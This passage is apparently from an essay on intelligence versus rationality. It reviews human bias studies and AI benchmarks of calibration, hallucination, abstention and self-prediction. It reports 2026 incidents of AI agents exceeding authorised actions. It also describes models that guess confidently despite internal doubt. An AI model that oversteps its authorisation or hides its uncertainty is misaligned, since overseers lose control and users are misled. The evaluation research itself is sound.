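*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared non-experts with experts in climate science, psychological statistics or investment. The experts were less overconfident and more confident in their correct answers. But they were at least as confident as non-experts in their wrong answers, and their confidence was similarly poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Experts' high confidence is more justified on average because they are right more often, but how confident an expert sounds gives a client little help in deciding which piece of advice to ignore.

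### Stanovich's distinction between intelligence and rationality

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that intelligence tests leave out a large part of good thinking. They measure how well people reason when told to, but rationality also depends on whether people notice that they need to reason and whether they make the effort.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Most people who say 10 cents could do this sum easily, but they don't check their answer.

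*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many classic biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. Several of these biases affect judgements of risk. In the framing effect, for example, people respond differently to an operation with a 90% survival rate than to one with a 10% death rate. In the conjunction effect, people think two things together are more likely than one of them alone. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich adds that myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence from one's own point of view, is almost independent of intelligence among university students.

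In a further experiment, though, Stanovich and West found that people with higher cognitive ability were less prone to two other biases, denominator neglect and probability matching. Someone who neglects denominators would rather draw from a bowl with 8 winning balls out of 100 than from one with 1 out of 10, although the first gives an 8% chance of winning and the second 10%. Probability matching means guessing each outcome as often as it occurs. If a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, someone who guesses red 70% of the time is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while someone who always guesses red is right 70% of the time.

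The difference may depend on whether people can see that there is something to work out. The two bowls are side by side, so anyone who thinks to compare the percentages can find the better one. In the British Psychological Society article, Stanovich says that framing and similar effects are largely independent of intelligence in experiments where each person sees only one version of the problem. A patient who hears only about the 90% survival rate has no reason to suspect that the wording affects them. People in real life usually hear only one version too.

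This part of Stanovich's argument is the most relevant to a risk-blind agent. Such an agent might solve any problem about risk that someone gave it, but never raise one itself. It might give an excellent answer if asked how often plans like Plan B fail for reasons nobody listed, but it would act on its 2% figure if nobody asked. Tests that state the problem clearly would miss this weakness.

### The reply that the two overlap

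Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found a stronger connection. They gave 331 people several intelligence tests and four rationality tests. Two of the rationality tests measured base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is. For example, if someone picked at random from a group of 995 nurses and 5 doctors is described in a way that sounds like a doctor, they are still probably a nurse, unless the description is extremely strong evidence. The other two tests covered the conjunction effect and how people test a rule.

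Any single test is a noisy measure, so Burgoyne and colleagues used a statistical method that estimates what several tests have in common. The estimated correlation between rationality and general intelligence was 0.54. This is strong for psychology, but intelligence still accounts for only about 29% (0.54 squared) of the differences in rationality between people.

If intelligence and rationality both follow the usual bell curve, about one in ten people who are two standard deviations above average in intelligence (roughly the top 2%) would be below average in rationality. A large university would probably have some of these people on its staff.

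Differences in sampling may partly explain why Stanovich found so little overlap. Burgoyne and colleagues tested people with a wide range of ability, while much of Stanovich's work is on university students, whose ability varies less. If the correlation is 0.54 in the whole population, it would fall to about 0.31 in a group whose intelligence varied only half as much. Experiments that show each person only one version of a problem also can't measure how biased each individual is, which makes a correlation with intelligence harder to detect. But Stanovich and West did find a correlation for some biases, so these problems probably don't fully explain the low overlap.

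Thompson et al. (2018) challenge the idea that intelligent people do better only because they stop to correct a first impression. They asked 224 people to judge problems either by statistics or by stereotypes, and gave half of them a strict deadline. When statistics and stereotypes conflicted, people with high cognitive capacity did better when judging by statistics, while people with low capacity did better when judging by stereotypes. The deadline did not change this pattern. When high-capacity people were supposed to use stereotypes, the statistics even interfered with their judgements. Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that intelligent people may have practised statistical reasoning until it became automatic. If so, they might not need to notice that a problem calls for statistics, as long as it resembles problems they have practised.

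On balance, the evidence suggests that rationality and intelligence are not separate, but that they overlap too little for an intelligence test to replace a test of rationality. Burgoyne and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who made bad decisions had worse outcomes in life than better decision-makers with similar fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. So the part of good judgement that intelligence tests miss seems to affect people's lives.

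### Seeing bias in other people

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. If they are in fact no less biased, this is a failure of the fourth ability, knowing how reliable one's own judgement is. West, Meserve and Stanovich reported in 2012 that the blind spot was larger in people who scored higher on measures of cognitive sophistication. The New Yorker covered the result under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A commenter on the LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* pointed out that the headline misrepresents the paper, which reports that most biases are weaker in people with higher cognitive ability.

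Intelligent people who say they are less biased than average might therefore be right. Mandel, Collins and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 653 and 404 people (*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, 2022). Participants read descriptions of several biases and rated how far they and the average participant showed each one, on a scale from 1 to 7. In both experiments, cognitive ability correlated weakly (0.20) with the size of the blind spot.

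The second experiment also measured six actual biases. People with higher ability were less prone to three of them:

- anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it
- outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it happened to turn out
- belief bias, which means accepting a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true

Ability made no clear difference to the other three, including the conjunction effect. These results only partly match those of Stanovich and West, who had found no connection between ability and anchoring.

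Intelligent people thus had some reason to think they were less biased, but that doesn't seem to be why they thought so. For five of the six biases, people who claimed a bigger advantage over others were no less biased than anyone else. The exception was the halo effect, in which one good quality makes people think better of someone's other qualities.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the blind spot comes partly from how researchers ask about it. Participants read that people in general have each bias, but read nothing about themselves in particular, so they may rate the average person as biased simply because they believe the description. Consistent with this, about three-quarters of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, and ratings of others varied less than self-ratings. The blind spot is therefore weak evidence that intelligent people lack self-knowledge, but it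 also doesn't support the idea that intelligence reliably brings self-knowledge.

### Choices between gambles

Economists often study risk by asking people to choose between a gamble and a guaranteed sum of money. These choices mostly reflect people's attitude to risk rather than how well they understand it, since someone who fully understands a gamble may still turn it down.

Confusion can also look like a taste for risk or a dislike of it. Suppose ten questions each offer a safe option and a gamble, and everyone would choose the safe option seven times if they thought carefully. Someone who answered half of the questions at random would choose it only about six times, and would seem more willing to take risks. If the gambles were better, so that careful people chose the safe option three times, the same person would choose it about four times and seem less willing. Less intelligent people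 could therefore appear either more or less willing to take risks than others, depending on the questions, even if everyone had the same attitude to risk.

Even a perfect measure of risk attitude wouldn't show whether highly intelligent people understand risk better. If they took more gambles, they might be better at calculating averages, or they might just be richer and better able to afford a loss. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to ask people what they think the odds are, as Dawson did with the odds of survival.

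### From people to a superintelligence

Human studies show that highly intelligent people can still be poor at judging risk or at knowing when they are wrong. These studies can't show whether this remains possible at levels of intelligence far above the human range.

In people, a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and rationality implies that about 10% of those two standard deviations above average in intelligence are below average in rationality, as are about 0.5% of those four standard deviations above. For a superintelligence, the same calculation would give a probability of practically zero, but it assumes that the correlation holds for machines. Burgoyne and colleagues found that much of the link between rationality and other mental abilities comes from attention control, the ability to stay focused on a goal and suppress automatic responses. People need it both to solve difficult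 puzzles and to resist tempting wrong answers. A machine that solved puzzles in some other way might not have this link at all.

Cars are a useful comparison. Fast cars usually have good brakes because manufacturers know that their buyers need them. But a powerful engine doesn't give a car brakes, and a builder who cared only about speed could leave them out. Someone who had only seen cars on sale might wrongly conclude that any vehicle capable of 500 kilometres an hour must have superb brakes.

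The existence of brilliant people with poor judgement also doesn't show that a superintelligence could have poor judgement. The gap between these people's intelligence and their judgement is modest. An investor who is excellent at mathematics but overconfident about shares is still within the normal human range at both. A risk-blind superintelligence would be far better than people at most things and worse than many of them at judging risk. Perhaps an agent that capable would examine its own record and correct the problem, as the commenter on Arbital's article expected. Studies of people can't test this, because no participant is anywhere near that capable.

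The tests also cover some of the four abilities much better than others. To score an answer, a researcher needs to know the right one, and usually offers a short list of options. This works well for testing probabilities and confidence in quiz answers, but poorly for testing whether people notice that a probability has little evidence behind it, or allow for something that isn't on the list. Even in the COVID-19 study, the questions named the figures people had to consider. Few people would have thought to give a range for COVID-19 deaths in January 2019, before the disease existed.

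## Tests and live records of current AI systems

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have improved far more in a few years than any person could. If ability brings an awareness of uncertainty, the newest and strongest models should be much better than older ones at predicting when they are likely to be wrong. They are on some tests, but part of the improvement comes from being wrong less often, and models with similar knowledge can differ enormously in how often they guess.

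### Calibration on very hard questions

An early Anthropic paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), found that the company's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. Anthropic also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before giving one. The models did this well, but their predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

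Later tests used harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from graph theory to Biblical Hebrew. For each question, the model gives an answer and its confidence, from 0% to 100%. To compute the calibration error, testers group the answers by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They square the gaps, average the squares weighted by group size, and take the square root.

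Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and gets 30% of those right, a gap of 60 points. It is 50% confident on the other 40 and gets 20% of those right, a gap of 30 points. Its calibration error is

√(0.6 × 60² + 0.4 × 30²) = √2,520 ≈ 50.

The first eight models to take the exam, most of them from 2024, had calibration errors between 73 and 89. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives later figures from Scale AI, which helped to organise the exam. The table compares some of the results. The last column is the sum of the two before it. This is the highest average confidence the model could have had, because its average overconfidence can't be larger than its calibration error.

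| Model | Date of figures | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | January 2025 | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 | January 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |

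Calibration errors fell a lot in a year, but this doesn't prove that the models got better at recognizing their limits. A model that gave 95% confidence for every answer would have an error of 92 if it got 3% of the answers right, and 49 if it got 46% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is compatible with such unchanging confidence. GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 can't have been that confident on average, so their stated confidence may have fallen somewhat as their accuracy rose.

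Accuracy has continued to rise. In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the exam, 55.5%, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. A model with that accuracy that gave every answer 95% confidence would have a calibration error of about 40, lower than any in the table, even though its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

The exam also makes models look more overconfident than they are. Phan and colleagues tested each question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer, so the remaining questions were ones that models of the time tended to get wrong. The trick questions in some human calibration studies have the same effect. Some of the official answers are also wrong, which adds to the apparent overconfidence. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from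 40% to 48% and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the corrected questions alone, its accuracy rose by 30 points and its calibration error fell by 29.

Calibration errors can be very small on an easier task. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), two leading models read police reports of road crashes and estimated the probability of various facts about each crash. One model had a calibration error of about 0.3 percentage points, and the other's was roughly ten times as large but under 3 points. The paper concludes that calibration depends on the individual model.

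### How often models guess

A calibration test asks the model for a number, but it is often more useful to know whether a model will admit that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, with the help of an automated question writer. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The score is

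index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

Abstentions and partly right answers count as zero. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so accuracy minus the index is the percentage of wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't get right.

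A model that never answered would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models when the test came out in November 2025. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8. The table compares some of the launch results with standings Artificial Analysis has published since. The index for GPT-5 and most of the last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Standings from | Accuracy | Index | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
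|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 4.8 | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | −10 | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | early 2026 | 56% | 16 | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 55% | 33 | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | summer 2026 | 65% | 43 | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | autumn 2026 | 68% | 46 | 22% | 69% |

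Accuracy nearly doubled in a year, but the hallucination rate shows no clear trend. GPT-5.5 answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5, but when it didn't answer correctly, it was at least as likely as GPT-5 to give a wrong answer rather than decline to answer. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in Artificial Analysis's standings, but its index was 13 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

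These rates are not entirely comparable, because the questions a model still can't answer correctly tend to be harder and more misleading as it learns more. Claude Fable 5.1's rate covers the 32% of questions it didn't answer correctly, while Claude 4.1 Opus's covers 64%, including many that the newer model finds easy. The newer model might therefore have a higher rate even if it is better at recognising when it doesn't know an answer.

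Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are easier to compare because their accuracy is almost the same. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed the older model's early lead mainly to its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 18 percentage points fewer wrong answers and only 1 point fewer right ones. If the two models knew the same facts, only about one in 19 of the answers the newer one withheld would have been right. It therefore seems to have withheld mostly guesses that were likely to be wrong, rather than becoming more reluctant to answer in general. The newer model may also have known a few more facts, in which case it withheld more right answers than the 1-point drop suggests.

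Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis's most recent standings, from autumn 2026, with an index of 54. It is not among the three most accurate models, the third of which scored 66%, so its accuracy can be no higher. It therefore answered at most about 12% of the questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate can't be much above 35%, which is much lower than for the models in the table. The strongest evidence that models are getting better at detecting gaps in their knowledge thus comes from a very new model. The three most accurate models answered at least as many questions correctly but guessed more often.

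A model can get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer almost everything, so a low rate isn't enough by itself. In the summer of 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, but Artificial Analysis listed it far behind the leaders in both accuracy and index score. Jackson and colleagues also found that a model's general intelligence does not reliably predict its score on their index.

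A low index also doesn't prove that a model can't tell when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose two models are both perfectly calibrated, and each is 90% confident on 50 questions and 30% confident on another 50. The first answers everything, gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and has an index of 20. The second answers only the questions on which it is 90% confident, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and has an index of 40. The second scores higher because it skips the questions it is likely to get wrong, although both models estimate their reliability equally well.

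### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes false answers to both stages of a language model's training. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. This works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but not for people's birthdays, which don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their estimate applies the Good–Turing rule for estimating how much remains unseen.

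A model can make these errors and still be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in its text, and they reproduce a 2023 chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after later training. A model that matches those frequencies will sometimes produce a plausible falsehood. A model could avoid falsehoods entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise saying "I don't know", but then it wouldn't match the frequencies of ordinary text.

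Post-training, in which developers turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant, should teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers want high scores on popular tests that reward guessing. They examined ten of these tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Grading by accuracy alone also ignores how confident the model is.

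Consider a model that is 30% confident in its best answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs nothing, answering is worth 0.3 points on average and abstaining is worth 0. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, answering is worth

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4,

so the model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose that testers choose a confidence threshold *t*, tell the model what it is, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model then gains from answering only if its confidence is above *t*.

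| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Average score for answering at 30% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any above 0% | 0.30 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 |

On 1,000 questions where a guess has about a 30% chance of being right, a model that always guessed would get about 300 more right answers than one that always said it was unsure. The guessing model would therefore rank higher on any test with no penalty for wrong answers. Developers who kept whichever version scored higher would keep the guessing model, even if they didn't want an overconfident one.

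This explanation is plausible but incomplete. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers and its instructions warn against them, yet many models still guess. Kalai and colleagues could reply that a warning can't undo a habit learned in training, and that this one doesn't specify how confident a model has to be before it answers. Their theory also doesn't explain why models from companies that compete on the same tests guess at such different rates. Developers are under pressure to reward guessing, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that they can reduce it without losing much accuracy.

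### Questions that have no good answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on more than 35,000 questions that nobody could answer, including questions with false premises, questions about things nobody knows, and mathematics problems from which the researchers removed essential facts. In one example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A model gets credit for asking for the missing facts or pointing out the problem, as well as for saying that it doesn't know.

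Questions that leave out necessary information, such as a weight, come closer than a quiz to testing whether an agent notices that its evidence is inadequate. In a quiz, a model can learn which subjects it is weak in, but to recognise that a weight is missing, it has to compare what the question provides with what an answer needs.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested how well 20 models abstain from answering questions when they should. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current ones. Scores ranged from near perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near zero on one set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

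Two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the same models without the extra training in reasoning, even on mathematics and science questions, where this training is meant to help. One of them got more answerable questions right when allowed a longer chain of thought, but it abstained no better on one set of unanswerable problems and worse on another. When a question left out a fact needed to answer it, both reasoning models often invented the fact and gave a definite answer.

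The researchers also followed a model called Tülu through successive stages of its training. Its ability to abstain fell in the last stage, when it received rewards for answers that a program could check. This supports Kalai and colleagues, since rewarding only right answers doesn't teach a model that some questions have no right answer. But Tülu and the two reasoning models were openly available systems much weaker than today's best, and results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the researchers varied how long it reasoned. The 24% figure is therefore evidence of what reasoning training can do, but it doesn't establish what every developer's version of it does now.

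The models' chains of thought often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to say when it isn't. The models in AbstentionBench did better when given instructions on when to abstain, which also suggests that they already had part of the ability. But Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such instructions fix an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

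### Whether models foresee their own success

An agent needs to know in advance whether it is likely to succeed at a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

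In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offer a model nine contracts, one after another. The model earns $1 if it accepts a contract and succeeds, and loses $1 if it accepts and fails. They chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them, and accepting every contract therefore earns nothing on average. A model that estimated its success rate at 80% would predict earnings of $0.60 per contract, or $5.40 from all nine. A model that could predict exactly which tasks it would complete would accept only those and earn about $4.50.

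Each model could see all its earlier attempts and results, so it had the information it needed to correct itself. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profits stayed near zero throughout. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. But it was still overconfident and no better at telling which tasks it could do. It succeeded largely because it was risk-averse. An agent that weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, for example, accepts one of these contracts only if it puts its chance of success above two thirds. Caution can therefore partly make up for an agent's poor knowledge of its own abilities, and an observer who looked only at profits might mistake caution for self-knowledge.

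The third experiment used 499 longer software repairs, in which the model could use tools such as a code editor up to 70 times and gave a new estimate after each use. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They quickly became confident on tasks they went on to complete, but their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident, and reasoning models did no better than others.

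The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. Barkan and colleagues also had no human programmers to compare with the models, and in the first two experiments they had to turn off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before estimating its chances. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found systematic overconfidence in agents, and ruled out leniency toward their own work as an explanation.

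Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, distrusts models' self-reports because their training data contains enough human writing about introspection for them to imitate it. He borrowed a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself.

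To some extent, many models answered the questions they would get right and delegated the others to a teammate. After Ackerman controlled for clues such as a question's subject and length, the correlation between getting a question right and choosing to answer it was at most 0.3 for all 17 models, which accounts for no more than about 9% of the remaining variation in their choices. Newer models did better, but some were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had been right every time. Their low scores may be due more to a habit of answering than to a lack of self-knowledge.

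Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have said. The model is shown a question it has answered before, without its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. To give a different answer, it has to predict its earlier one and avoid it. Ackerman compared this with a version in which the model was told only that its answer had been lost. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but the effect was modest. The models that did well in this game were not always those that did well at delegating.

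### Forecasts of real events

A model may have seen the answers to a quiz in training. *ForecastBench* (2024) avoids this problem by asking models to forecast events that haven't happened yet. In its first results, the best models did worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs its own contests for AI systems, reported a similar result in May 2025 in "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots", which *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites. Neither result covers the models of late 2026.

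Live contests need many questions to measure calibration. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), Metaculus compares AI systems with one another on about 300 questions and with a group of about ten experts on about 100. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that only 48 questions are available for comparing AI with people. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 48 independent events an 80% chance, anywhere from 69% to 92% of them could easily happen by luck alone. With 300 events, the range narrows to about 75% to 85%. A model that is overconfident by 10 points could therefore still look well calibrated on 48 questions.

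*AIA Forecaster* also criticizes many of the questions for having little to do with important decisions, such as those about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings. In all of these contests, somebody else has already thought of the event, so a model that gives an excellent estimate of whether a ceasefire will hold until June may never have raised the question itself.

### Whether a model acts on its doubts

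Barkan and colleagues found that the models lost money because they overestimated their chances of success. Given those estimates, every model's choices of contract were roughly rational, which suggests that stated confidence guides action. But the models gave their estimate and decision for each contract together, so a model that has just put its chance of success at 80% may accept partly to be consistent.

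In AbstentionBench, models expressed doubts while reasoning and then gave definite answers. Unlike in the contracts, they weren't asked for a probability or told the consequences of a wrong answer. The two results are compatible if current models use their uncertainty mainly when someone draws attention to it, just as many people avoid a bias only when they can see that there is something to work out. This would matter in practice because someone who gives an agent a long task won't usually stop it before each step to ask how likely that step is to fail.

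Failures outside such experiments are harder to interpret. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents went beyond what anyone had authorised. An agent might do this because it never considered that its action could cause harm, because it considered the harm and thought it very unlikely, or because it expected the harm and carried on for the sake of its task. Only the first two are failures to understand risk.

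A record of what the agent did is usually the same in all three cases. Its written reasoning may help, but Kirichenko and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead, and an agent that never mentions a danger may still have taken it into account. An estimate the agent gave before it acted would be better evidence. Investigators could also test the agent on similar tasks in which the harm would ruin its own work instead of somebody else's. If it became careful, it had probably understood the danger and disregarded it. Real incidents rarely provide either kind of evidence, but Barkan and colleagues' contracts are informative because the models stated their odds in advance and the losses came out of their own earnings.

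### What the tests would miss in a superintelligence

These systems show that a model can surpass most people at answering expert questions and still be bad at recognizing which of its answers are wrong. Training can change this without changing much else, as it seems to have done between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So at current levels of ability, getting better at answering questions doesn't automatically make a model better at recognizing its errors. A superintelligence developed from the same methods could have the same weakness if its developers rewarded only right answers.

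A superintelligence might, however, notice the weakness and fix it, as the commenter on Arbital's article expected any superintelligence to do. Barkan and colleagues' contracts are a small test of this idea, because each model could see its own failures and had a reason to learn from them. Some models improved, but all remained overconfident. This is evidence that a record of failures and an incentive aren't always enough, but nine contracts are a very short record, and a superintelligence would presumably be far better at learning from its failures.

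The tests would also become less useful as the system improved. Suppose a superintelligence gets 99% of its answers right and claims to be certain every time. Its calibration error would be 1 point, smaller than that of one of the two models that read the crash reports. It would score 98 on the AA-Omniscience index, far above Gemini 4 Carbon. It would lead almost any ranking without ever expressing doubt, and the 1% of answers it got wrong might include the ones that mattered most. The testers would also need to know the right answers to questions at the limits of its ability, and some of the answers that experts wrote for Humanity's Last Exam were already wrong.

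These tests provide the least evidence about whether an AI system allows for outcomes that are not on the list. Testers can't write a question about something nobody has thought of, but they can hide something they know from the agent. They might give it a long project, let everything go smoothly for months, and then change a rule it had no reason to question. The resources it had kept in reserve by then would be better evidence of this ability than its answer to any question about surprises.
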